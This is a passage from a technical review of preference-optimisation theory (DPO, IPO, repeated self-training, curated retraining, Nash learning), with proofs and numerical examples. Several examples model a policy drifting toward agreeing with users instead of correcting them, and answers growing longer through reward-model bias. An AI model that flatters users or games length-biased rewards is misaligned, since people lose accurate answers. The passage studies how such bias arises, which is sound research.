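The smoothness assumption is especially demanding. The log-linear form implies a value of L, but it is too large to give a useful rate, so Wu and colleagues assume a smaller one. At each step, their bound multiplies the initial gap by (L/μ)(1 − 2sμ + s²L²), where s is the step size and μ the smallest curvature. Even with the best step size, this factor is below 1 only if L/μ is less than about 1.62, which requires the objective to curve almost equally in all directions. Standard proofs for strongly concave functions have no such limit, so the restriction probably comes from this proof rather than from SAIL.

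Earlier bilevel analyses had slower rates but covered more general models. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) allows neural networks and replaces strong concavity with weak gradient domination, a looser condition linking the size of the gradient to the distance from the best value. It cites an earlier analysis with a sample complexity of ε^(−18). Wu and colleagues compare their result with a 2025 bound for general bilevel problems.

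| Analysis | Type of guarantee | Samples | At ε = 0.01, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 2024 | Global | ε^(−7/2) | 10,000,000 |
| General bilevel problems, 2025 | Local | ε^(−3) | 1,000,000 |
| Penalised SAIL, squared gradient | Local | ε^(−2) | 10,000 |
| Penalised SAIL, objective gap | Global on the bounded set | ε^(−1) · log(1/ε) | 460 |

The algorithms cannot be ranked by these numbers, because ε measures different errors and the assumptions differ. The last rate is also for the penalised objective, whose optimum moves further from that of SAIL's own objective as γ grows.

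In the experiment closest to the theory, Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer of Llama-3-8B. Adding the penalty to SAIL raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 5 to 13 per cent. With a more common method that also adapts other layers, the penalty raised it from 23 to 34 per cent.

### Random label noise and systematic error

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study labels that flip at random with a known probability q below one half. Flips pull every win rate towards 50 per cent. At q = 0.1, a true rate of 90 per cent becomes 82 per cent, and ordinary DPO learns the weaker preference however much data it has. Their corrected loss is

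[(1 − q) · L(y_w, y_l) − q · L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2q)

where L is the DPO loss for the recorded order or its reverse. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels.

For log-linear policies with d parameters and good feature coverage, the error is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2q). At q = 0.25 the noise doubles this bound, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes four times as many comparisons. At q = 0.4 it takes 25 times as many. Developers rarely know q, and Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation.

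The correction for flipped labels works because the flips do not depend on what the answers contain. Suppose that in 60 per cent of comparisons, careful annotators would prefer an answer that corrects the user to one that agrees with the user. If 15 per cent of labels flip at random, 57 per cent of labels still favour the corrective answer. If the same number flip, but always in favour of agreement, that share falls to 45 per cent. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the corrective answer 98 per cent of the time with clean labels, 94 per cent with random flips and 12 per cent with one-sided flips.

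More comparisons reduce the random error but not the systematic error, so they make the last result more certain. With 100 comparisons and one-sided flips, the correction would still win a majority by chance about 13 per cent of the time. With 10,000, it almost never would.

Algorithmic stability does not protect against systematic error either. Li and colleagues warn that if the training data contain societal biases, stability implies that "these biases will be propagated to the deployed model", and they recommend auditing the data. Their assumption that rewards are linear could also lead developers to underestimate errors when human preferences are more complex.

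Generating new answers does not solve the problem if the same biased source labels them. Kim and colleagues assume that labels follow the true preferences exactly, and note that the policy otherwise converges to the preferences of whoever or whatever supplies the labels. They also analyse training on a reward model's scores instead of sampled labels. This removes labelling noise and reduces the error from order n^(−1/2) to order 1/n, but their bound has a separate term for the reward model's error, which neither larger batches nor more rounds reduce.

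## Repeated rounds of training on the model's own outputs

Drawing new comparisons from the current model improves coverage, but it also lets the model influence its own training data. The on-policy guarantees limit this influence by assuming that the original reference policy is kept and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Developers often also replace the reference with a recent model, and real preferences may contain cycles. Repeated training can then oscillate indefinitely or settle on a policy that nearly always gives the same answer.

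### Three controls over repeated training

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* treats each round as an exact solution of the IPO objective, which multiplies an answer's reference probability by the exponential of η times its win rate. Over repeated rounds this gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(η · w_t(y))

Here w_t(y) is the rate at which y beats a random opponent from the mixture μ_t = λπ_t + (1−λ)π_0, where π_0 is a fixed source of answers. Developers control three quantities:

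- α sets how closely the reference follows the current model. At 0 the reference never changes, and at 1 it is the model from the previous round.
- λ is the share of compared answers that come from the current model.
- η is the optimisation pressure, 1/β.

This update has the same form as He and colleagues' update with two KL penalties, so here too a reference that follows the model raises the effective pressure. If the gap between two answers' win rates settles at d, their log odds settle at the reference's value plus ηd/(1−α). The factor 1/(1−α) raises the pressure tenfold at α = 0.9. At α = 1, the log odds keep growing for as long as the gap persists.

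### How the choice of opponents affects one round

Win rates depend on the opponents, so the source of the comparisons affects the IPO optimum even with unlimited data. In one example, answers A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy is uniform and η = 10. When all three are equally common as opponents, C's win rate exceeds B's by 0.204, and the optimum makes C 7.7 times as likely as B. If C makes up 80 per cent of the opponents and A and B 10 per cent each, the gap widens to 0.223 and C becomes 9.3 times as likely as B. The gap widens because A is a less common opponent, and B and C differ less in how often they beat A, since both usually do. This adds to the concentration that KL-regularised training already produces in a single round.

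The paper proves that shifting the comparisons towards higher-ranked answers sharpens the policy in this way when preferences have a consistent order, but only for some pairs of answers. The gap between the pair's win rates must be at least as large, on average, against the top-ranked opponents as against all opponents, no matter how many top-ranked opponents are counted. B and A do not meet this condition, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.204 to 0.166 in the example. The condition holds among good answers that are rare and far better than the rest. If 1 per cent of possible answers are good and all others have rewards at least 5 lower, a difference of 0.14 between the good answers is enough. Text generation plausibly fits this case, since most possible strings are useless.

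Without such a consistent order, the choice of opponents can change which answer ranks first. Suppose answer 1 beats answers 2 and 3 in 55 per cent of comparisons each, and answer 2 beats answer 3 in 95 per cent. If opponents are drawn uniformly from the three answers, answer 2 has a win rate of 0.63 and answer 1 has 0.53, so IPO favours answer 2 even though it loses to answer 1 head to head. The paper proves that DPO's optimum is independent of the opponents only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

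### Oscillation under cyclic preferences

Suppose there are three answers, and people prefer rock to scissors, scissors to paper and paper to rock, each with probability ½ + a. The uniform policy is a fixed point because every answer wins half the time against it. But if rock becomes slightly more common, paper wins more often and gains probability, which then helps scissors, then rock again.

Near the uniform policy, each round rotates the deviation from uniform and multiplies its size by √(α² + a²η²λ²/3). The policy therefore spirals outwards and never settles if

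α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1

At α = 1 this holds for any cycle, however weak, as long as some comparisons come from the current model.

A second theorem gives a sufficient condition for convergence under any preferences:

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖₂ < 1

P is the matrix of preference probabilities, and ‖P − ½‖₂ is the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector after ½ is subtracted from every entry. Under this condition, each round shrinks the difference between any two policies' log probabilities by at least a constant factor, so the last iterate converges to the same fixed point from every starting policy.

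With a = 0.3, each answer beats the next in 80 per cent of comparisons, and the norm is a√3, about 0.52. If α = 0.9 and λ = 1, the second theorem guarantees convergence for η below about 0.38, and the first guarantees oscillation for η above about 2.5. Neither theorem covers the values in between. The calculation near the uniform policy shows that small deviations die out in this range, but a policy that starts further away might still cycle.

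At η = 3, each round rotates the deviation by 30 degrees and enlarges it by 4 per cent, so the policy completes a full rotation in about 12 rounds. If one of the three answers agrees with the user, the rate of agreement rises and falls over those rounds. The round in which developers stop training then determines whether the released model agrees with the user more or less often than the reference policy does.

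Common settings can lie well inside the unstable region. At β = 0.1 (η = 10) and the same α and λ, a cycle in which each answer beats the next 58 per cent of the time is enough to make training unstable. With a fixed reference (α = 0), the win rate must be about 67 per cent. DPO is less stable than IPO at the same pressure. Its oscillation condition multiplies the second term by 16 because log odds near an even split change four times as fast as win rates. This lowers the threshold in the example from 2.5 to about 0.63.

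The convergence guarantee is less useful for text. For arbitrary preferences over N possible answers, the paper shows only that the norm is at most (N−1)/2. With a fixed reference, λ = 1 and just 1,000 answers, this bound guarantees convergence only for η below about 0.004. The norm can also be positive when preferences contain no cycle. For example, if one of two answers wins 80 per cent of the time, the norm is 0.3. Both theorems suggest the same remedies: lower pressure, a reference that follows the model less closely and a larger share of comparisons from a fixed source. Other researchers have designed algorithms that converge under cyclic preferences.

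### Collapse under ordered preferences

Preferences with a consistent order remove the cycles, but repeated training can then concentrate on a single answer. The collapse theorem assumes that each answer does at least as well as the next-ranked one against every opponent, and strictly better against at least one. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this whenever no two rewards are equal. If α = 1 and some comparisons come from the fixed source, the policy converges to the top answer and its entropy falls to zero. If α is below 1, the top answer's share eventually stays above

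1 − 1/(exp(ηλδ/(2(1−α))) − 1)

Here δ is 1−λ times the smallest gap between the win rates of neighbouring answers against π_0. The bound approaches 1 as η/(1−α) grows, but the share never reaches 1, because in the long run the log odds between two answers can move at most η/(1−α) from their value under the reference.

Answers A, B and C show how this happens. C beats every possible opponent at least 15 percentage points more often than B does. At α = 1 and η = 10, the odds of C against B therefore grow at least fourfold every round with any sampler. The table gives the outcome of repeated training for other values of α when half of the opponents come from the current model and half from a uniform source.

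| α | η/(1−α) | C's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 98.7% |
| 0.9 | 100 | Over 99.9999% |
| 1 | No limit | 100% |

A single round from the uniform policy gives C 87 per cent. With a fixed reference, further rounds add almost nothing, so most of the collapse in this example comes from moving the reference. The theorem's bound understates how strongly the policy concentrates. It is about 91 per cent for α = 0.9, and it is uninformative at λ = 1 because δ is then zero.

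The paper argues that a more diverse reference policy cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration, because its influence fades over the rounds. The update rule supports a weaker claim. As long as α is below 1, the log odds in the limit equal the reference's full log odds plus the preference term. A reference that gives rarer answers more probability can therefore offset moderate pressure, but not the pressure of 100 in the third row.

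Small biases accumulate in the same way. Suppose people choose a long answer over an equally good short one 55 per cent of the time, and the starting policy writes each half the time. At η = 10, one round raises the share of long answers to 62 per cent, and it stays there if the reference is fixed. If the reference is always the previous model, the share reaches 92 per cent after five rounds and 99.3 per cent after ten. It keeps rising because people still choose the long answer in 55 per cent of comparisons with short ones.

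### Simulations and an experiment with language models

To test the predictions on less artificial preferences, the paper used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 model answers with human scores for several qualities. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the simulation picked one quality at random and used the logistic function to convert the score difference into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistently ordered preference matrices, each comparing four answers. The simulation then applied the update rule 3,000 times for each matrix and setting, starting from a uniform policy.

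On the cyclic matrices, a higher α or ηλ led to larger average oscillations, although results varied widely between matrices. On the ordered matrices, raising either quantity drove the final entropy close to zero. These simulations iterate a formula and don't train a language model, so they test whether the theorems extend to other preference matrices, not whether networks behave this way. The cycles arise because the simulation chose a quality at random for each pair. If it had used the same quality for all pairs, every matrix would have followed the Bradley–Terry model, which allows no cycles.

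Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, trained language models over repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the latest model wrote the answers and became the new reference, while a separate reward model ranked the answers. This corresponds to α = 1 and λ = 1. Shen and colleagues found that benchmark performance improved over the rounds, but the answers became excessively long, which eventually limited further progress.

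Their one-round comparison isolates the effect of training on the model's own answers, because the same reward model ranked both those and the dataset's answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user instructions, Mistral-7B's answers averaged 1,623 characters after training on the dataset's answers and 2,198 after training on its own. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16.4 to 25.2 per cent, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 20.8 to 23.7 per cent. Shen and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss responds too strongly to pairs of very similar answers, which are common when one model writes both. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from a steady bias towards length in the reward model, which would accumulate as in the example above.

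### When error and variety shrink together

Concentration is harmless when there is only one correct answer and the reward identifies it. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse such a case, where each answer is a number and its reward is minus the squared distance from the correct value. The policy is a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the prompt. Each round uses the previous round's policy as the reference.

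Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) adds 2/β to the inverse of its variance. If the starting variance is σ₀², then after t rounds both the variance and the distance between the mean and the correct value are

β/(β + 2tσ₀²)

times their starting values. With β = 1 and σ₀² = 1, both fall to a third after one round and to a twenty-first after ten. In the long run they shrink like 1/t. This is slower than the exponential collapse for a short list of separate answers, because values close to the correct one earn almost the same reward and lose probability slowly.

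The result assumes that the true reward determines the preferences, that the comparisons cover all possible values, and that training finds the exact optimum in every round. Like the earlier convergence proofs, it also holds for a mistaken reward, but the policy then concentrates around the wrong value.

Kim, Bai and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for two rounds, each time replacing the preferred answers with the model's own best answers according to a reward model. The final model beat one trained by ordinary DPO in 58.6 per cent of comparisons.

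### Retraining on outputs that people select

A similar loop can arise without deliberate preference training. Users of image generators often choose one of several images, and the chosen images end up in public datasets that developers may then use to train new models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this process. In each round, the model produces K candidates, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model learns to imitate the picked outputs. The loop uses no reward model, rejected examples or KL penalty.

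Suppose a model gives two outputs equally often, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. With two candidates per choice, the better output's share rises to 62 per cent after one round, because a quarter of the time both candidates are the worse output. With a very large number of candidates, it rises to 73 per cent. In that limit, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r) and normalises them, so t rounds of curation give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1. People who share their favourite outputs can therefore apply strong preference optimisation without intending to.

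For any number of candidates, Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

((K−1)/K) · Var(exp(r))/exp(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The increase can stop only when the outputs no longer differ in reward. The average therefore approaches its maximum while the variance vanishes. If the starting model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability, the final model is the starting model restricted to those outputs. Several outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, so the loss of variety is complete only if there is a single best output.

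Mixing in data from a fixed reference distribution prevents this collapse. If the share of curated outputs in the training data is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates per choice, the KL divergence from the reference distribution stays bounded. With two candidates and one third curated data, the divergence never exceeds 0.69. With four candidates, which is common in image generators, the bound is guaranteed only if less than a quarter of the data is curated. Even with the reference data mixed in, the average of exp(r) stays above its starting level.

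An experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, shows how this process can create an unintended bias. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on outputs selected for a classifier's confidence, regardless of class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal over the rounds. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still increased before levelling off. Confidence thus acted like a learned reward that favours a trait only through a correlation. The experiment used images, and a classifier rather than people selected the outputs.

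### Stable policies that nobody would choose

Under curation with fixed preferences, a policy is a fixed point whenever all the outputs it produces have the same reward. For example, a model that always gives the worst answer stays as it is, because users have nothing else to select. But this fixed point is unstable, because if the model occasionally gave a better answer, users would pick that answer more often and its share of the outputs would grow.

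When users' preferences adapt to the model, even a bad collapsed policy can be stable. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) represent each output by a feature vector and users' preferences by another vector, and define the reward as their inner product. After every round, the preference vector moves some way towards the average features of the new model's outputs, so people come to like what they see most often. Without reference data, every policy that always gives the same output is an equilibrium once preferences have adapted to it. If no other output has the same features, this equilibrium is also locally stable.

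For example, suppose an answer that agrees with the user has the feature +1 and an answer that corrects the user has the feature −1. With two candidates per choice and Bradley–Terry choices, the theorem guarantees convergence to constant agreement if the model already agrees 93 per cent of the time and the preference value is at least 0.5. If the signs are reversed, it guarantees convergence to constant correction. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the model reaches depends on its starting point, not on the accuracy of the answers.

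Wei and colleagues describe this as a process in which even a slight advantage eventually leads to dominance, but their local convergence theorem requires the winning output to start with more than 75 per cent of the probability, even under the most favourable conditions. They also prove that, with enough reference data, training reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point. The proof bounds how much one round of curation can magnify the difference between two models, and for Bradley–Terry choices this factor is about 139. The guarantee therefore appears to cover only training mixes with less than 1 per cent curated data, although much larger shares may be stable in practice.

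### Models that train on each other's outputs

Public data contains the outputs of many models, so a model may train on another model's outputs as well as its own. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mix of real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs. If the share of real data is large enough, both models converge to a unique stable point. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, which deep networks do not have.

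At this fixed point, increasing the amount of curated data for one model can lower its own average reward. With a single model, more curation in the rewarded direction improves alignment, but with two models the change also passes through the other model and comes back altered. In the example Zhang and colleagues use to show this, training would not reach the fixed point. Deviations from it grow because the matrix that carries a change from one model to the other and back has an eigenvalue of about −1.64.

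The reversal can also occur in a stable system. Suppose more curation directly raises a rewarded trait by 1 and lowers a second trait by 1.5. Each exchange between the models returns half of the change in each trait, plus 0.4 of the change in the other. Repeated training converges, but the rewarded trait ends up about 1.1 lower than without the extra curation, because the loss in the second trait keeps lowering the first.

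Zhang and colleagues observed a reversal with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. One model's curators preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool ones. The researchers raised the curated share of the warm model's training data from 50 to 60 per cent. The warm model's reward increased when at most 30 per cent of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but decreased in a setting with a larger share. The conflict between the two preferences is a simpler explanation than the feedback in the theorem, because people had chosen some of the additional curated images for their cool colours.

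## Algorithms that settle when preferences are cyclic

Repeated training can circle forever when preferences form a cycle, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed. Game-theoretic methods therefore aim for an equilibrium instead of an optimum. An equilibrium exists whatever the preferences are, and the final policy of several recent algorithms provably converges to one. The equilibrium policy still reflects any taste that most annotators share.

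### Why no reward can represent a cycle

Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three answers from best to worst. One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can match these majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Each annotator's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are pooled.

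Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward can match the direction of every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the reward differences to reproduce the size of each majority. They also prove that, when there are many answers, a cycle is almost certain if at least three annotators' rankings are independent random draws from a distribution with bounded weights. However, that cycle may involve only answers that a trained model would never give.

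A reward model fitted to cyclic preferences still produces a ranking, but small changes in the population can overturn it. In the example, with equally many comparisons of each pair, the three rewards tie. If the first group shrinks by one percentage point and the others grow by half a point each, C gets the highest reward. If the first group grows by one point instead, A gets the highest reward. Without a KL penalty, the RLHF optimum therefore switches from always giving C to always giving A.

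*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to argue for an equilibrium, which changes smoothly. Here the equilibrium's shares for A, B and C move from 32, 35 and 32 per cent to 34, 31 and 34 per cent. The RLHF optimum also changes smoothly once it includes a penalty, so the contrast matters most when β is small.

### From an optimum to an equilibrium

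Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads two answers and estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a random annotator prefers y to y′. Averaging over answers sampled from two policies gives P(π ≻ π′), the rate at which π beats π′. The target is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

This is a symmetric game in which the two players' win rates sum to 1. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, π* wins at least half the time against every other policy. If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. With three equal groups, π* gives each answer a third of the time.

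Munos and colleagues also define a regularised game, in which each player pays β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. This game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π*_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*_β)/β)

The formula is the same as the one for the IPO optimum, with the policy itself as the opponent. Repeated IPO therefore has the same fixed point when the reference is fixed and comparisons are drawn only from the current model. Repeated IPO oscillates without reaching this point, but an algorithm that takes a different path can reach it.

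### Why self-play circles while its average converges

In plain self-play, the policy gives more probability to whatever beats its current version. With step size s, the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(s · P(y ≻ π_t))

If the equilibrium uses every answer, it ties with every policy, and a short calculation gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) + log Σ π_t(y) · exp(s · [P(y ≻ π_t) − ½])

A policy ties with itself, so the term in square brackets averages zero under π_t. Because the exponential function is convex, the logarithm then can't be negative. The policy therefore never gets closer to the equilibrium, and it moves away whenever some answers win more often than others. Smaller steps slow this drift but leave the policy on a nearly closed loop.

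The policy can cycle even though every version beats the one before, so rising win rates against the previous model are not evidence of convergence. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) restates this improvement guarantee for Direct Nash Optimization, which is built on the same update.

The average of all the policies does converge. With N answers, a uniform start and step size s, the standard bound for this update implies that after T steps no answer's win rate against the average policy exceeds one half by more than log N/(sT) + s/8. With three answers and the best step size, the bound limits every opponent to a 51 per cent win rate after about 5,500 steps.

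For language models, using the average takes a lot of storage. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 5,500 checkpoints would fill 88 terabytes. Averaging the weights into one network avoids storing every checkpoint, but it doesn't average the answer probabilities. Munos and colleagues tried a version of weight averaging on summarisation, and their two averaged models won 48 and 51 per cent of comparisons with an RLHF model.

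### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy with the reference and then improves on the mixture:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−sβ) · π_ref(y)^(sβ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(s · P(y ≻ π_mix))

The opponent is the mixture, not the current policy. Each step cuts the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by a fraction sβ and adds at most 2s². A fixed step size therefore leaves an error of up to 2s/β. With steps that shrink as 2/(β(t+2)), the final policy satisfies

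KL(π*_β ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T+1))

The bound depends strongly on β but not on the number of possible answers. Reaching a divergence of 0.01 takes about 800 steps at β = 1 and 80,000 at β = 0.1. The proof assumes a tabular policy, known win rates and an exact solution of every update.

The language-model version replaces the exact update with policy gradients. On summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 as judge, the best model used a mixture weight of 0.125 for the reference. It beat the RLHF model 59.8 per cent of the time, a model trained by pure self-play 59.2 per cent, and a model trained only against the fixed starting policy 83.7 per cent. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites the 59.8 per cent figure. Munos and colleagues caution that their method and RLHF relied on different learned models and that the settings weren't tuned, so the figure can't establish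 which method is better.

### Magnetic preference optimisation

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, keep the current policy as the opponent in their theory but add a constant pull towards a fixed policy, the magnet. Each step maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − β · KL(π ‖ π_magnet) − (1/s) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

If s is at most β/L², where L limits how quickly win rates respond to changes in the policies, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1/(1+sβ) per step, so the policies converge instead of cycling. At β = 0.1, L = 1 and the largest allowed s, each step removes about 1 per cent of the divergence, and a hundredfold reduction takes roughly 460 steps. Solving for π shows that this is the update from the previous section with a slowly moving reference and low pressure per round.

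To reach the equilibrium of the original, unpenalised game, Wang and colleagues periodically replace the magnet with the latest policy. They prove that if training solves each regularised game, each new equilibrium is closer to that of the original game than the previous one was.

In a rock-paper-scissors game where each answer beats the next 80 per cent of the time and β = 0.1, ordinary repeated training moves the policy away from the equilibrium. Each round, the policy takes a full IPO step against its old version and then resets the reference, which doubles any small deviation. Solving the whole regularised game before each reset halves the deviation instead, because the policy then plays against its new version.

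In practice, Wang and colleagues reset the magnet (the reference policy) and the opponent together after a set number of steps. With GPT-4o as judge, Gemma-2B trained for safety beat its supervised starting model in 51.8, 69.9 and 79.5 per cent of comparisons after rounds one, two and three. Llama-3-8B's average on general benchmarks rose only from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds. Keeping the reference fixed gave worse results, which they read as support for targeting the original equilibrium. But resetting the reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

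### Extragradient preference optimisation

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, make the policy respond to a prediction of its next version. For logits θ, each round has two steps:

θ_half = (1−sβ) · θ_t + sβ · θ_ref + s · P(· ≻ π_t)

θ_{t+1} = (1−sβ) · θ_t + sβ · θ_ref + s · P(· ≻ π_half)

Both steps start from θ_t, and only the opponent differs. This is the same idea as the prediction step that stopped the cycling under safety constraints. For tabular policies, the expected divergence from the regularised equilibrium after T rounds is at most

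(1−sβ)^T · KL(π*_β ‖ π_0) + 4σ² · log(3N)/β

where σ measures the noise in the estimated win rates and N is the number of answers. The bound requires s ≤ 1/(β+2N+1), so with 1,000 answers and β = 0.1 the divergence falls by a factor of e only every 20,000 rounds. Noise is costly too. In the same setting, σ = 0.1 leaves an error bound of 3.2, and reducing it to 0.03 requires σ = 0.01, or about 2,500 comparisons per answer in every step.

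Zhou and colleagues show that gradient steps on an IPO loss reproduce the update exactly, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve an inner optimisation problem each round. The equivalence requires pairs drawn uniformly from all answers, which they approximated by sampling from the model at a high temperature. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safety prompts, with another fine-tuned Gemma model supplying the preferences and judging the results. The best checkpoints beat the reference policy in these shares of comparisons:

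| Method | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|
| Extragradient | 77.4% |
| Nash-MD, through the IPO loss | 72.9% |
| Online IPO (self-play) | 72.8% |
| Magnetic | 71.9% |
| Nash-MD, through policy gradients | 55.2% |

The two versions of Nash-MD differ by almost 18 points, far more than the best versions of the four methods differ from one another, so an algorithm's implementation can matter more than its convergence rate.

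The experiment also gives little evidence of cycles. The magnetic model beat Nash-MD, and both beat the reference, so the three policies form a consistent order. Zhou and colleagues call the preferences non-transitive because the magnetic model did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference, despite beating Nash-MD head to head. Policies that mix good and bad answers can produce this pattern even when a single reward explains every comparison of answers.

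### Nash Prox and policies with trainable weights

The guarantees so far cover policies with a free probability for every answer. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse policies with trainable weights, starting with self-play by policy gradients. They prove that the final policy converges if

β · m ≥ G²

Here m is the constant in a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and G limits how quickly the answer probabilities change with the weights. The best response to the policy changes whenever the policy does, which makes convergence difficult. A strong enough penalty keeps the best response from changing too fast. Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether the condition is necessary, but in their simulations self-play with a small β failed to improve steadily.

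Their remedy adds a second penalty, of weight β′, for moving away from the policy π_k reached at the end of the previous stage. Each stage then solves an easier game with total weight β + β′, and its solution becomes the next π_k. The second penalty vanishes when the policy stops changing, so the limit is still the regularised equilibrium for the original β. If each stage leaves a squared error of at most ε, then after k stages

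KL(π*_β ‖ π_k) ≤ (1 + β/(2β′))^(−k) · KL(π*_β ‖ π_0) + 2ε/β²

With β′ = 10β, reducing the first term by a factor of 100 takes about 95 stages. At β = 0.1, the second term multiplies the remaining error by 200. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons in total for a tabular policy with one prompt, and 1/ε⁴ for trainable policies across prompts. At ε = 0.01, that is 10⁴ and 10⁸ comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

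The theorem covers weights shared between answers, but it requires smoothness, growing batches and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition up to an approximation error. Nobody has shown that large language models meet these requirements. Labbi and colleagues' results also suggest that m can be extremely small for softmax policies.

The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, replaces π_k with a running average of the weights. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B and used a separate, larger Gemma model as the judge. Nash Prox beat the supervised model in 94.3 per cent of comparisons, online IPO in 56.3 per cent and online DPO in 53.4 per cent, with margins of error below 2 points. Online DPO, which isn't designed to find an equilibrium, also beat online IPO, so Nash Prox's gains may come from steadier optimisation rather than from handling cycles. Nash-MD and extragradient training were too slow to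 include, at an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

### Which equilibrium training reaches

| Method | Equilibrium reached by the final policy | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularised | 1/T |
| Magnetic, fixed magnet | Regularised | Exponential |
| Magnetic, resetting magnet | Original | None proved for the resets |
| Extragradient | Regularised | Exponential, down to a noise floor |
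| Proximal point | Regularised | Exponential in stages, down to an error floor |

The regulariser can change the equilibrium substantially. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The original equilibrium always gives A, but in the regularised one the log odds of A equal the reference's log odds plus 0.1/β. A's share is therefore 73 per cent at β = 0.1 and above 99.9 per cent at β = 0.01. In the label-noise example, RLHF with the same 60 per cent majority and β = 0.1 gave the favourite 98 per cent of the time, because it uses the difference in log-odds reward, 0.41, instead of the difference in win rates, 0.1. The same β therefore keeps the policy much closer to the reference in Nash learning than in RLHF.

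When preferences are cyclic, regularisation can favour answers that the reference rarely gives. In the 80 per cent rock-paper-scissors game, suppose the reference gives rock 60 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each. At β = 0.1 the equilibrium gives rock 40 per cent, paper 39 per cent and scissors 21 per cent. Paper gains most because it beats rock, the reference's most frequent answer. An opponent that always plays paper wins 55.5 per cent of the time against this policy, so the policy is not an equilibrium of the original game.

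Wang and colleagues regard this shift as a failure to reflect true preferences. Munos and colleagues defend the penalty, arguing that the preference model may be accurate only near the reference policy. Their argument is stronger for text, where an unpenalised search can find answers outside the preference model's training data.

A small β brings the equilibrium of the penalized game close to that of the original game. Zhou and colleagues prove that extragradient training with β proportional to ε comes within ε of the original equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, apart from logarithms and the step-size limit. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty. Its method predicts the next opponent from the last one, and after an initial phase it converges exponentially to an equilibrium of the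 original game. The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability. Text does not meet this condition, because most possible strings lose to any sensible reply. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on simulated games.

These results also assume that the preferences are known or easy to query. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) says the theory of learning preferences during training is still limited. It proposes an exploration method that removes an exponential dependence on the KL weight without training a preference model.

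### What an equilibrium guarantees about bias

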